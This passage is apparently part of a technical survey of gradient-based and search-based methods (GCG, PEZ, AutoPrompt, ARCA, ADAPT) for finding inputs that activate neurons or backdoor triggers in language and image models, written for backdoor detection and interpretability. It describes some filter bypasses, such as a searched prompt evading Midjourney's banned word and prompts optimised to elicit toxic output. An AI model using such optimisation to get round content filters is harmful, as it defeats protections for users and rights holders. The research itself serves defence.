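A language model can serve as a learned prior for text, because it can score how natural a text is. Blur and jitter have no obvious counterpart, since neighbouring words are not usually similar and moving a word can change a sentence's meaning.

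### Do the pictures explain the network?

A recognisable generated image may still activate a network differently from a real photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on Inception-V1, an image classifier. For each class, such as cats, they generated an image that maximised the class's output, then compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by real images of the same class. On their similarity scale, 1 was the level for two real images of the same class and 0 was the level for images of different classes.

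Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the generated images scored close to 0, meaning that a generated cat was about as similar to real cats as a real pizza was. The similarity rose only in the later layers. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such images to suggest hypotheses and testing them by other means.

They also proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest values, and the inputs that produce them, is not enough to predict its values elsewhere. Without other information, always guessing the midpoint between the two values gives the best guarantee. This holds for neural networks in general and even for convex functions, which are bowl-shaped. The proof is about the worst case, so pictures may be more informative for the networks people train in practice. The result also matters less for a trigger search, because the investigator needs only one input that sets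 off the behaviour and can check a candidate by running it.

Later work has produced better pictures, partly by no longer seeking the highest possible activation. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjusted an image until its activations were distributed similarly to those of real images. They then classified the results with ResNet50, the network under study, and CLIP, a separate OpenAI model that matches images with captions.

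| Method | Correct class, ResNet50 | Correct class, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Wave patterns, as in *Feature Visualization* | 21% | 7% |
| MACO, which fixes the wave strengths in advance | 29% | 13% |
| DeepInversion, which matches feature statistics | 100% | 30% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| Real photographs | not reported | 69% |

The wave-pattern method and MACO mostly failed to produce images that ResNet50 assigned to the intended class. ResNet50 assigned all of DeepInversion's images to the intended class, but CLIP recognised fewer than a third of them, so success on the network under study is a weak test. In a study with 58 participants, people found VITAL's images easier to interpret. But VITAL needs real images that activate the chosen unit, and someone searching for an unknown trigger doesn't have any that contain it.

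Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why penalties alone often give poor pictures. In high dimensions, the single best-scoring point can be very unlike typical examples. A bell-shaped distribution with 768 independent dimensions has its most probable point at the centre, for example, but nearly all samples lie about 28 standard deviations away. They therefore sample images from

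$$q(x) \propto p(x) \, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of a natural image, $s(x)$ is the unit's activation and $\beta$ controls how much the activation counts. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, supplies $p(x)$. Four people rated the results for 100 units without knowing which method had produced them. The average score was 2.92 out of 4, against 1.92 for MACO at similar activations.

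Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network. This is a serious drawback for backdoor detection, because an attacker may use an odd patch of pixels as the trigger. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues show in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that someone who controls a model's training can also manipulate these visualisations.

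### Images and sound as inputs to language models

Many language models now accept images or sound as well as text. These inputs are continuous, so the investigator doesn't have to project the search result onto tokens. For an image, the investigator can round each pixel to one of the usual 256 brightness levels and give the model an ordinary image file.

If the trigger is a visual pattern, this search could in principle recover it directly. If the trigger is a phrase, an optimised image might still produce the payload, but that image would be an unintended trigger and might give no clue to the wording. The image may also be as unnatural as those that unconstrained searches produce for image classifiers.

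Defenders have used trigger searches much more for image networks than for language models. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes trigger reconstruction as popular for images and methods for text as less mature. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) groups defences for models that combine text and images into cleaning the training data, repairing the trained model and catching suspicious inputs during use, with no category for trigger searches.

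In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a defensive search for backdoors in the text half of CLIP and two similar models. It avoids projection differently, by never converting its result into tokens. The backdoors they studied make any caption containing the trigger produce the same output, such as the vector for "cat". They noticed that the trigger also makes the model's internal vectors for all the words in the caption unusually alike. Their method, AMDET, inserts one adjustable embedding at the start of ordinary captions and optimises it to make these vectors alike in the same way. The optimisation also pushes the output away from what the model normally produces for the caption and from what a trusted model produces. The investigator doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload.

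Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored models and 1,800 clean ones, with triggers of up to 15 tokens. A single optimised embedding could replace a trigger of any of these lengths. AMDET detected about 89% of the backdoored models and took five to six minutes per model on one consumer GPU.

The search also found vectors with backdoor-like effects in clean models, including OpenAI's original CLIP. AMDET tries to filter these out by examining how the score changes around each vector, since it tends to change more smoothly and regularly around planted backdoors. The published precision figures imply that AMDET still flagged about 9% of clean models. At that rate, if one model in a hundred had a backdoor, roughly nine out of ten flagged models would be clean.

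The optimised embedding can reveal the payload. When Wang and colleagues passed it to an image generator, the pictures resembled those the real trigger produced. But the embedding is not text, so an investigator cannot tell from it which words to look for or filter out.

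## Turning optimised embeddings back into words

The simplest way to turn optimised embeddings into tokens is to convert them after the search finishes. Other methods use real tokens during the search, either by converting the embeddings at every step or by feeding the model mixtures of tokens that gradually narrow to one.

### Choosing the nearest token

Nearest-token projection compares an optimised embedding $e$ with the embedding $v$ of every token in the vocabulary $V$, and picks the closest:

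$$\text{proj}(e) = \arg\min_{v \in V} \|e - v\|$$

Choosing the token closest to an optimised embedding is quick, but the result depends on how the investigator measures closeness. Baeumel and colleagues used cosine similarity, which ignores length. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) used the dot product, which favours tokens with long embeddings. Suppose one token is at (1, 0), another is at (2, 2), and the search ends at (1.2, 0.4). The first token is nearer in distance (0.45 against 1.79) and has the higher cosine similarity (0.95 against 0.89), but the second has the higher dot product (3.2 against 1.2).

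A more serious problem is that the nearest token may not affect the model in the same way as the vector it replaces. Khashabi and colleagues showed how large the mismatch can be. They optimised continuous prompts, which are lists of embeddings that go before a model's input and make it perform a task. The model was GPT-2 Large, and the five tasks included judging whether a film review was positive. They also chose an unrelated text for each prompt and penalised the prompt for moving away from it:

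$$\ell'(p) = \ell(p) + \gamma \, \frac{\|p - c\|^2}{L}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ measures the model's errors on the task with prompt $p$, $c$ holds the embeddings of the unrelated text, $L$ is the number of tokens, and $\gamma$ was 0.01.

One experiment used 62 unrelated texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. On four of the five tasks, the optimised prompts projected to the chosen text almost word for word, with an average overlap of at least 94%. Accuracy was at most 2% lower than with prompts optimised without a penalty. One prompt for rating film reviews projected exactly to a line of computer code that keeps a number within a range. Texts that correctly described the task did no better, lowering accuracy by 1.6% on average, compared with about 1.4% for the unrelated texts.

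Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that a whole region of vectors projects to each token. Vectors within a region can have very different effects because a deep network can amplify small differences in its input. The effect was stronger in larger models. The penalty reduced accuracy on one task by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2% in the largest. The effect was weaker for very short prompts. With four tokens, the overlap with the chosen text stayed below 60%.

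These experiments steered the search towards unrelated text, and even started it there. They show that misleading vectors exist near any text, but they don't measure how often an ordinary search ends at one. A sinister phrase may have nothing to do with the vector's effect, and a vector with a harmful effect may project to a harmless phrase. The investigator therefore can't judge a projection by reading it, and has to run the projected text through the model and measure the target again.

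### The pseudoinverse

*Language Model Features* uses a different conversion, which treats the optimised embedding as a weighted mixture of token embeddings and picks the token with the largest weight. If the rows of a matrix $E$ are the token embeddings, a vector $a$ with one weight per token gives the embedding $E^\top a$.

The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, but each embedding has only 768 numbers, so infinitely many sets of weights produce the same embedding. The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse selects the set with the smallest sum of squares:

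$$a = E \, (E^\top E)^{-1} e$$

The weight on a token with embedding $v$ is therefore $v^\top (E^\top E)^{-1} e$. This is a dot product that gives less importance to directions in which the vocabulary's embeddings are generally large.

Even the largest weight can be a very small part of the mixture. If $e$ is exactly the embedding of a real token, the formula gives that token a weight of 768/50,257, or about 1.5%, on average, and spreads the rest over other tokens. Some weights may also be negative, and a negative amount of a token has no meaning in text.

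The method produced the Llama results described earlier, in which trained and untrained models gave the same words. An error may have made the conversion return the vocabulary entry with the same number as the neuron. Without the untrained model as a control, "called" and "Item" would have looked like plausible findings.

For inputs of one token, an investigator can check a search against the true answer by trying the whole vocabulary. This takes about two seconds for the smallest GPT-2 on a modest GPT-era data-centre GPU, the Nvidia T4. *Language Model Features* made this check on the four GPT-2 neurons mentioned earlier, which are in the first layer, and also tried two other gradient searches:

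| Method | Neuron 0 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token tried | Pwr | Claud | Peb | View |
| Gradient search, ordinary distance | for | im | G | $ |
| Gradient search, cosine distance | ! | " | qu | $ |
| Gradient search over token weights | cris | Cola | Cass | Holt |

None of the gradient searches found any of the tokens that won the exhaustive search. In the trained GPT-2, the same four tokens won in layers 2, 4 and 8, but in the untrained model the winners changed from layer to layer.

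At the same speed, trying every pair of tokens would take about 28 hours. *Language Model Features* builds longer inputs by finding the best single token, then the best token to add after it, and so on, which takes a few seconds for four tokens. But this method could easily miss a backdoor that responds only to a complete phrase, because the first word of the phrase might have no effect by itself.

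### Projecting at every step

A search can project its vectors onto the nearest tokens after every step, rather than finding out only at the end how well those tokens work. But a small step rarely moves a vector far enough to make a different token the nearest, so the projection often undoes the step. Suppose the only tokens are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the search maximises the second coordinate, $f(e) = e_2$. Starting at (1, 0) with a step size of 0.3, it moves to (1, 0.3). The nearest token is still (1, 0), so the search returns there and repeats the same step forever. A larger step size would let it reach (0, 1), but the right size varies from problem to problem.

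Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, solved this with a method called PEZ, which keeps the unprojected vector between steps. They borrowed the idea from research on networks whose weights can take only a few values. Each step of PEZ works as follows:

1. Find the token nearest to the stored vector.
2. Run the model on that token and compute the gradient there.
3. Apply the gradient to the stored vector, not to the token.

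In the example, the stored vector keeps each small step, so it moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.3), (1, 0.6), (1, 0.9) and then (1, 1.2). The nearest token to (1, 1.2) is (0, 1), which has the best available score, 1.

PEZ also measures the target only on real tokens, so it avoids the high scores between tokens that mislead an ordinary embedding search. Its remaining weakness is that a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes. Other tokens may be far away in embedding space, so the gradient can point towards one that turns out to be useless.

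Wen and colleagues tested PEZ by looking for prompts that would help GPT-2 Large classify film reviews. The model scored 80.8% with only a fixed template, 88.1% with PEZ, and 93.4% with a continuous prompt, which doesn't have to be text. Two methods that project after every step and discard the unprojected vector scored 87.6% and 88.3%, so PEZ had no advantage over them on this model. It did better than both when the researchers gave the same prompts to other models. On OPT-6.7B, a larger model from a different family, PEZ's prompts scored 72.4%, against 65.3% and 61.7% for the other two methods and 58.7% for the template.

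Many of the prompts were only partly readable. In another experiment, PEZ searched for eight tokens that described a picture, using a model that matches images with captions. For a photograph of a campfire under the stars, it found "milkyway" and "campfire", along with strings that aren't words. An investigator could learn a lot from such a result. Prompts of 16 tokens worked best overall. Longer prompts kept improving the score that PEZ was optimising, but not the images that an image generator made from them. The extra tokens evidently raised the score through quirks of the matching model.

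The image generator Midjourney had banned the word "Afghan" to stop people from reproducing a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl. Wen and colleagues excluded the banned word, searched for other tokens with a similar effect, and found a prompt that reproduced the photograph. A search for a backdoor could similarly find text that produces the payload but has little in common with the planted trigger.

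### Mixtures of tokens

The Gumbel-softmax method starts with a mixture of many tokens and gradually forces the search to choose one. The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. For each position in the text, the search stores one adjustable number per token and does the following:

1. Apply softmax to the stored numbers, which gives a probability $p_v$ for each token $v$.
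2. Add random noise $g_v$ to each $\log p_v$, divide by a temperature $\tau$, and apply softmax again:

$$w_v = \frac{e^{(\log p_v + g_v)/\tau}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{(\log p_u + g_u)/\tau}}$$

3. Feed the model the weighted average of the token embeddings, $\sum_v w_v v$.
4. Use the gradient of the target to update the stored numbers, lower the temperature slightly, and repeat.

The temperature controls how evenly the weights are spread. Without noise, two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have weights of 0.52 and 0.48 at a temperature of 5. The weights are 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, and 0.98 and 0.02 at 0.1. By the end of the search, when the temperature is low, the mixture is almost a single token.

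The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, with $g_v = -\log(-\log u_v)$ for a random $u_v$ between 0 and 1. With this noise, each token's chance of getting the largest weight equals its probability. The token with a probability of 0.4 therefore gets the largest weight 40% of the time, so the search keeps trying it instead of settling immediately on the most probable token.

Mixtures stay within the region that the token embeddings surround, so the vectors can't grow without limit. They can still mislead the search, as a small example shows. Suppose there are tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target is

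$$f(e) = \max(0,\; 0.8 - |e_1 - e_2|)$$

An even mixture of the two tokens is at (0.5, 0.5), where the coordinates are equal, and scores 0.8. At either token alone, the coordinates differ by 1 and the score is 0. The search therefore moves to the even mixture while the temperature is high. As the temperature falls, the mixture has to shift towards one token, and the score drops to 0.4 at weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and to 0 at 0.9 and 0.1.

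If a third token scores 0.3 by itself, it is the best real answer. But the even mixture of the other two already has the highest possible score, so including the third cannot raise it. By the time the score falls, the third token's weight may be too small for the search to bring it back.

### Success on a small model

*Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) compared Gumbel-softmax with simpler methods on Imaginet, a small network trained on 566,435 image captions. One half of Imaginet predicts the next word, and the other half predicts visual features of the scene. The researchers looked for five-word inputs that would strongly activate 160 neurons in the output layer and groups of neurons in the hidden layer.

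The baseline was the most activating five-word sequence in the captions. Three methods did worse than this baseline after their results were converted to real words: optimising the embeddings directly, optimising unrestricted token weights, and optimising softmax weights without noise or a falling temperature. The directly optimised embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the nearest word. Only Gumbel-softmax beat the baseline, and it did so in both halves of the network.

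| Neuron | Best sequence in the captions | Gumbel-softmax result |
|---|---|---|
| Visual, food | "pizza a sandwich and appetizers" (48.4) | "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" (64.5) |
| Next word "umbrella" | "a woman sitting under an" (13.3) | "campbell lawn raincoat under an" (17.5) |
| Next word "race" | "finish line at a horse" (9.5) | "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (13.3) |

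The misspellings come from Imaginet's own vocabulary. The results are not sentences, but they are informative. For example, the best caption for the "race" neuron mentions only horses, whereas the optimised text shows the neuron also responds to motorbikes.

Baeumel and colleagues object to restricting the search to words because unrestricted vectors activate BERT's neurons much more strongly. They think the restriction hides what a neuron really responds to. This is a reasonable concern when describing a neuron, but it matters much less for finding a trigger, since anyone who uses the trigger through a text interface has to enter real tokens.

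### Failure on BERT

In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler applied Gumbel-softmax to BERT, a much larger and more complex model. They started the search from one of the ten sentences in a large body of text that most activated the chosen neuron. Since the search could change any word, it should have been able to improve on that sentence.

The search raised the activation only some of the time. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570 and the sentence turned into gibberish. In other runs, the activation ended lower than it started. Changing one word at a time worked more often than changing the whole sentence, but still sometimes failed. The search failed completely when it could also change the special tokens that mark the start and end of BERT's input.

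They traced one failure to the falling temperature. When they tried every word in the vocabulary at one position in a sentence, "hands" activated the neuron most. But the search had given "hands" very little weight while it was still mixing many tokens. As the temperature fell, the choice narrowed to the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly. This matches the three-token example above, in which none of the tokens in a good mixture is good on its own.

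Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the tokens with the most similar embeddings, none of which ranked among the thirty most activating tokens for that position. Gradient search works best when activation rises steadily as the vector approaches the answer. Here, activation would have risen only when the vector was very close to "for", and the same could be true of a well-made trigger.

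Thompson and colleagues cite this study as a reason for searching over real tokens. The study gives selected examples but no success rate over many neurons, so it can't show how often the method fails. It does explain two ways the method fails, and neither is specific to BERT.

### Why reconstruction is easier

Bäuerle and Wexler had much better results when they asked the search to reconstruct a sentence. They ran the sentence through BERT and saved all the activations from one layer. Then they started from a random sentence of the same length and used Gumbel-softmax to make its activations match the saved ones:

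$$\min_x \; \|h_l(x) - h_l(x_0)\|^2$$

Here $x_0$ is the original sentence and $h_l$ denotes the activations in layer $l$. They aimed to minimise the difference, and the squared distance is one way to express that aim.

The search recovered most of the sentence from the early layers and less of it from later ones. At later layers, it soon replaced words like "for" and "and" with apparently random ones, and it replaced some others with words of related meaning, such as "duties" with "interests" and "sites" with "venues". It recovered a few words correctly from every layer.

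One advantage of reconstruction over maximisation is that it always has a perfect solution made of real tokens, whereas maximising a neuron has no such guarantee. The original sentence is that solution, because it reproduces the saved activations exactly. Reconstruction also doesn't reward extreme values, since overshooting a saved activation is as bad as falling short.

A ten-token sentence also provides far more information than the activation of one neuron, with 7,680 numbers to match in each layer of BERT instead of one. Many meaningless mixtures can make one number large, but few can match thousands at once. The results from Baeumel and colleagues are consistent with this. Optimised vectors activated single neurons 33 times as strongly as the best word did, but for groups of 450 neurons that respond to a particular word, they were only 1.7 times as effective as that word.

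The earlier two-token example also becomes easy. If the target embedding is (1, 0), the squared distance is 0 at the correct token and 0.5 at the even mixture, so the objective no longer favours the mixture.

Good reconstruction results show that the conversion to tokens works when the target is informative enough, which suggests that poor results are due in large part to the targets. They don't show that a method can find backdoors, because an investigator who doesn't know the trigger can't record its activations to use as a target.

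Bäuerle and Wexler also saved a sentence's activations, shifted the activation of one pronoun along a direction that separates "he" from "she", and reconstructed the sentence from the modified activations. In one case, the reconstruction also changed "her" to "his" at a position whose activation they had not shifted. An investigator could in principle shift activations along a suspicious direction and see which words change. But the pronoun results were not fully reproducible, and a trigger may be much harder to reveal than a pronoun.

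### SolidGoldMagikarp

In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins accidentally discovered rare inputs that made widely used models misbehave while using an embedding search for another purpose. They describe the discovery in their blog post *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). They were generating prompts that would make GPT-2 produce a chosen output, and their search kept the optimised embeddings close to those of real tokens. This approach relies on tokens with related meanings having similar embeddings, so they examined how the token embeddings were arranged.

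They used k-means clustering, which sorts points into groups around central points. Most groups made sense, but when they looked up the token nearest to the centre of each group, the same strange strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these tokens were close to the average of all 50,257 token embeddings. In GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.06 from that average, while a typical token was about 1.0 away.

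Web searches explained little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about the strings. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An older GPT-3 model answered such requests with evasions, insults and lines like "You are a banana."

They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and set aside the few thousand that it seemed to get wrong. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and asked it to repeat each list, which left 374 problem tokens. They judged 241 of these to be "merely confused", such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". The other 133 caused the stranger behaviour.

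The follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), measured the problem in open models. After three examples of correct repetition, GPT-J repeated only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, but all 100 ordinary English words and all 100 nonsense strings. Its success on the nonsense strings shows that GPT-J could copy text it had never seen, as long as the text consisted of familiar tokens.

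The likely cause is that developers build a vocabulary from strings that are common in one body of text, then train the model on another. Commenters on the original post traced several of the names to a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. Some members had posted so often that their usernames became tokens. If the developers filtered out those repetitive comments before training, the model would have had a token for " SolidGoldMagikarp" but almost no training text containing it. One commenter found that 99 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary never occur in a public recreation of its training data.

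These tokens are unintended triggers in a loose sense, but the behaviour they set off varies from token to token and even from one attempt to the next. Rumbelow and Watkins found them from the arrangement of the embeddings, not by maximising bad behaviour, and the tests on ChatGPT came afterwards. ChatGPT appeared to have been fixed by mid-February 2023, and a later review of the post describes the effect as mostly gone from newer models.

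Researchers can now look for such tokens without searching over embeddings. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) combines vocabulary analysis, signs in the model's weights and test prompts. The weights are informative because the input embedding of a token that never appears in training can stay close to its random starting value. Prompts like Rumbelow and Watkins's repetition test can then confirm whether the model handles a suspicious token badly.

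Under-trained tokens can mislead an investigator who converts optimised embeddings into text. In the models that *SolidGoldMagikarp II* examined, the anomalous tokens were among the nearest neighbours of almost every other token, so nearest-token projection could return them for unrelated vectors. Trying every real token doesn't remove the problem either. The exhaustive search of GPT-2 found that, in several layers, "ItemTracker", which is on Rumbelow and Watkins's list of anomalous tokens, activated one neuron more than any other token did.

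Banning these tokens from a search would be risky, however. A string that almost never appears in ordinary text makes a convenient trigger, because people are unlikely to set it off by accident. An investigator can instead test each token separately in the suspect model and in a clean model with the same vocabulary. If both models behave strangely, poor training is the likelier explanation, whereas a consistent payload in only the suspect model would point to a backdoor.

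## Using gradients to choose among real tokens

A search can avoid the conversion problem by keeping the input as real tokens throughout and changing one token at a time. It uses the gradient only to choose which replacements to try, then runs the model on each new text and keeps the one with the highest measured target value.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Measuring every possible replacement would be slow. A 12-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 600,000 single-token swaps, and each would need its own run of the model. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate the effects of all these swaps from one forward and one backward pass.

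Suppose a position in the text holds a token with embedding $e_{\text{old}}$, and $g$ is the gradient of the target $f$ at that embedding. The gradient predicts the gain from a replacement with embedding $e_{\text{new}}$:

$$f(e_{\text{new}}) - f(e_{\text{old}}) \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot g$$

This first-order estimate treats the target as linear and ignores curvature. Since $e_{\text{old}} \cdot g$ is the same for every replacement, ranking the vocabulary only requires $e_{\text{new}} \cdot g$ for each token. The product $Eg$ contains all of these values, where the rows of the matrix $E$ are the token embeddings. The backward pass gives a gradient for each position, which is enough to estimate all 600,000 swaps.

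Ebrahimi and colleagues used the estimate to fool a classifier that processed news stories one character at a time. They changed "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto, and the classifier's prediction went from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) later added a check on the estimates. It shortlisted the $k$ tokens with the highest estimates, ran the model on each one, and kept the best. Making the shortlist takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass, and checking it takes $k$ forward passes. With $k$ set to between 10 and 100, each step needed at most about a hundred runs of the model instead of tens of thousands.

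Shin and colleagues searched for words that would help models perform tasks. They found a string of real tokens that nobody would have written, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". When they added it after a film review, the model RoBERTa could tell positive reviews from negative ones with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt they had written by hand.

### How the estimate errs

The first-order estimate has the same weakness as PEZ, because it is reliable only for small changes and a swap is often a large one. Suppose that embeddings have just one number, the current token is at 0, and the target is $f(e) = e - 2e^2$. The gradient is $1 - 4e$, which equals 1 at the current token. Two replacements are available:

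| Replacement | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| Token at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Token at 1.0 | 1.0 | −1 |

The token at 1.0 has the better estimate, but choosing it would make the target much worse. The error comes from the missing term, $-2e^2$, so it grows with the square of the distance, from 0.08 for the nearer token to 2 for the farther one.

Running the model on the shortlisted tokens shows that the token at 1.0 is a bad choice, but the search can find the better token only if it is also on the shortlist. With a shortlist of one, we would test only the token at 1.0 and wrongly conclude that no swap improves the text.

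This also happens in real models. Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, used this kind of search to find pairs of tokens whose internal vectors had a chosen cosine similarity. In earlier layers, the tokens with the steepest gradients often failed to bring the similarity closer to the chosen value, as if the search had taken too large a step.

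One remedy is to average gradients from several points. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, put random tokens at the position they wanted to change, computed the gradient for each, and ranked replacements using the average. In the example above, the gradients at 0, 0.2 and 1.0 are 1, 0.2 and −3, which average −0.6. The two replacements now score −0.12 and −0.6. Neither prediction is accurate, but they rank the tokens correctly, so even a shortlist of one would contain the better token.

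Jones and colleagues tested their method, ARCA, by searching for prompts that made GPT-2 Large produce particular toxic comments. They compared it with AutoPrompt and with a search based on Gumbel-softmax. For three-token comments that at least one run produced, ARCA succeeded in 58% of runs on average, AutoPrompt in 29% and the Gumbel-softmax search in 4%. Jones and colleagues attribute ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt in this test to the averaging, since the rest of ARCA's ranking makes no difference when the output is fixed.

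Another remedy is to consider only nearby tokens. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searched for under-trained tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp". It asked a model to repeat a token and maximised the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible next tokens. At each step, it estimated the entropy only for the 32 tokens with the closest embeddings. Across ten models, the method found an average of 612 problem tokens among the first 1,000 it tested, compared with 554 for Land and Bartolo's method. Larger neighbourhoods generally gave worse results, which is consistent with the estimate becoming less accurate with distance.

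That task suits a local search, because under-trained tokens often have similar embeddings and the search can move from one to the next. But an investigator looking for a trigger may need to replace a token with one whose embedding is far away. A limit of 32 neighbours would make the estimates more accurate but could keep the search from reaching the trigger.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The most widely used search of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which dates from 2023. "Coordinate" refers to changing one position at a time, and "greedy" to taking the best option available at each step. To maximise an activation inside the model, GCG works as follows:

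1. Start with a text of fixed length, such as 12 random tokens.
2. Run the model and compute the gradient of the target at every position.
3. For each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the highest first-order estimates.
4. Create a batch of new texts, each of which replaces the token at one random position with a random token from that position's shortlist.
5. Run the model on these texts, keep the one with the highest target, and go back to step 2.

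Thompson and colleagues extended GCG into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which also favours natural text. They shortlisted 512 tokens per position and made 32 new texts per step from each text they were improving. For a 12-token text, the shortlists contain 6,144 possible swaps, so each step tests about 0.5% of them. Two runs from the same starting text will therefore test different swaps and may produce very different results.

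GCG can also get stuck at a local optimum, a text that no single token swap improves although a better text exists. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the target is 3 for "red red", 5 for "blue blue" and 2 for either mixture. Changing either token of "red red" lowers the target, so a search that accepts only improvements will stop there. Thompson and colleagues found that GCG and EPO frequently got stuck like this. Every 30 steps, they discarded all but one of the texts they were improving and continued from that one, which usually led to better results within ten steps.

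A result made of real tokens may still be impossible to type. For example, the search might find the tokens "hand" and "s", while the model's software turns the typed word "hands" into a single token. Wu and colleagues exclude individual tokens that don't survive conversion to text and back, but two adjacent tokens can still merge. An investigator should therefore convert the final result to ordinary text, enter it as a user would, and measure the target again.

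### Searching for the output as well

Token swaps can also help an investigator who knows what kind of payload to expect but not its wording. Jones and colleagues searched for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ together by maximising

$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

Here $\phi$ scores how well the pair fits a description, such as a harmless prompt with a toxic output. The second term measures how likely the model is to produce the pair's output, and $\lambda$ sets that term's weight.

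The first-order estimate is incomplete in this set-up because the gradient at an output token reflects how that token affects later ones, but not how likely the model was to produce it. So at the last output token, the gradient of $\log p(o \mid x)$ is zero. ARCA reads the missing probabilities directly from the model's predictions, which takes only one forward pass for the whole vocabulary. In tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J, ARCA reliably found harmless prompts with toxic outputs, while AutoPrompt never found one.

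ARCA also found French prompts that GPT-2 continued in English. For example, GPT-2 continued "faire affluent lieu versdu" with "is of the poor". This resembles the switch from English to French planted in Gaperon-8B, but nobody had planted a language switch in GPT-2.

The description in $\phi$ must also be chosen carefully. Jones and colleagues first used a neural network to score toxicity, but the search found outputs that the network scored as toxic when they were not. They switched to a simpler score that added up the toxicity of individual tokens.

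### Beam search without gradients

A search can use the language model's predictions instead of gradients to suggest tokens. Cardoso and colleagues tested a simplified version of BEAST, which builds a text from left to right using beam search. Beam search maintains a set of unfinished texts, called the beam. At each step, it extends every text in the beam with several likely next tokens, measures the target for each longer text, and keeps the best ones.

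Cardoso and colleagues kept 128 texts and tried 32 extensions of each, which gives up to 4,096 new texts per step. Beam search can handle this many because it needs no backward passes. The same forward pass measures the target and predicts the next token.

One disadvantage is that the search never revises earlier tokens. Cardoso and colleagues measured a latent's activation at the last token, which moves as the text gets longer. If a latent responds only to the word "foo", the search has to keep adding "foo" to the end, even if changing the earlier words would work better.

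Beam search may also be poorly suited to unusual triggers because, unlike GCG, it adds only tokens to which the model assigns high probability. An arbitrary tag or a few Latin words in the middle of English text would rarely be among them.

### How ADAPT combines the two

ADAPT, by Cardoso and colleagues, starts with beam search and then improves the results with token swaps. The beam search runs three separate beams of 30 texts each. It can insert tokens in the middle of a text as well as at the end, which avoids the "foo foo foo" problem. It then passes the best texts from any step to the swapping stage, so some may be shorter than the final length of ten tokens.

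The second stage lasts 25 steps. At each step, ADAPT makes new texts in one of two ways, chosen at random with equal probability. One is GCG's method of swapping in tokens with high first-order estimates. The other samples replacements from the model's own predictions, which requires no gradient. ADAPT keeps more texts before a sampling step because each one takes less compute to process.

ADAPT also keeps the texts from the three beams in separate groups. Otherwise, one good text and its close variants could soon replace everything else, and the search would again explore only a single local optimum. ADAPT reserves two places for each group and gives the remaining places to the texts that improve most on their own group's previous best, up to a limit per group. A group that is behind can therefore keep developing and may later overtake the others.

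### Results on 486 latents

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, beam search and EPO on 486 latents from Gemma 2 2B. They took 81 from each of six layers, spread from layer 3 to layer 25. Using categories from Graham and colleagues, they chose latents that differed in how often they activate, how many different tokens activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or longer passages. This table gives the share of latents on which each method reached a higher activation than its rivals:

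| Method | Higher than GCG | Higher than beam search | Higher than EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| Beam search | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |
| EPO | 36.8% | 49.8% | – |
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |

GCG did better than beam search in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The two methods also tended to fail on different latents, which helps explain why combining them worked. EPO was at a disadvantage because it also optimises for natural text, while the comparison was based only on activation.

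Some of ADAPT's lead may come from testing more texts rather than choosing them better, since its beam search adds many candidates that GCG never tests. All the latents came from one small model, and none was known to belong to a backdoor.

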